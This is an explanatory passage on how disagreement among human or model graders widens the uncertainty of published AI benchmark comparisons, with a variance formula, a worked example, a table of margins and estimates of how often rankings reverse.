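Grader error also affects the scores that developers publish. Suppose three people judge models A and B on 900 questions, and each person judges both models' answers to 300 of them. A leads by 2.5 points out of 100, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 30 points across questions. A developer who accounts only for variation across questions calculates a standard error of 30/√900, or 1 point. The 95% confidence interval for A's lead then runs from 0.5 to 4.5 points, so A seems to be better.

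That interval shows how much the lead might change with other questions and the same three graders. Other graders might like A's style less. Harshness cancels out here because each grader judges both models, but a preference for one model doesn't. The variance of the lead is therefore:

variance of the lead = D/N + G/K

D is the variance of the difference across questions, N is the number of questions, G is the variance in how far graders favour A over B, and K is the number of graders. If graders' preferences have a standard deviation of 3 points, G is 9, and the variance of the estimated difference is 900/900 + 9/3, or 4. The standard error is then 2 points, twice the first estimate, and the interval runs from −1.4 to 6.4.

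| Questions | Graders | Margin from questions alone | Margin including graders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 3 | ±2.0 | ±3.9 |
| 3,600 | 3 | ±1.0 | ±3.5 |
| 900 | 12 | ±2.0 | ±2.6 |

Quadrupling the number of questions halves the published margin of error but hardly changes the real one. Stanford AIMS Lab likewise argues that, for benchmarks in general, adding items does not fix disagreement between raters.

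A change of graders can reverse a ranking. If A's real lead is 2.5 points, a new panel of three graders with 900 new questions would put B ahead about 11% of the time. A calculation that includes only the uncertainty from the questions gives 0.6%. If the real lead is 1 point, the new panel would put B ahead 31% of the time. In the emoji study, an extreme case, leaving out one of the three annotators could change the winner.

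Developers can estimate the missing part by calculating A's lead separately for each grader and measuring how much it varies. With only three graders, that estimate is very uncertain. If the spread gave a standard error of 2 points, the usual statistical correction for so few graders would widen the margin to about ±8.6 points. A benchmark with a single model grader has no spread to measure, however many questions it includes. Its developers could have models from several companies grade the same answers and publish A's lead under each. The interval would still leave out any error that all the graders share.
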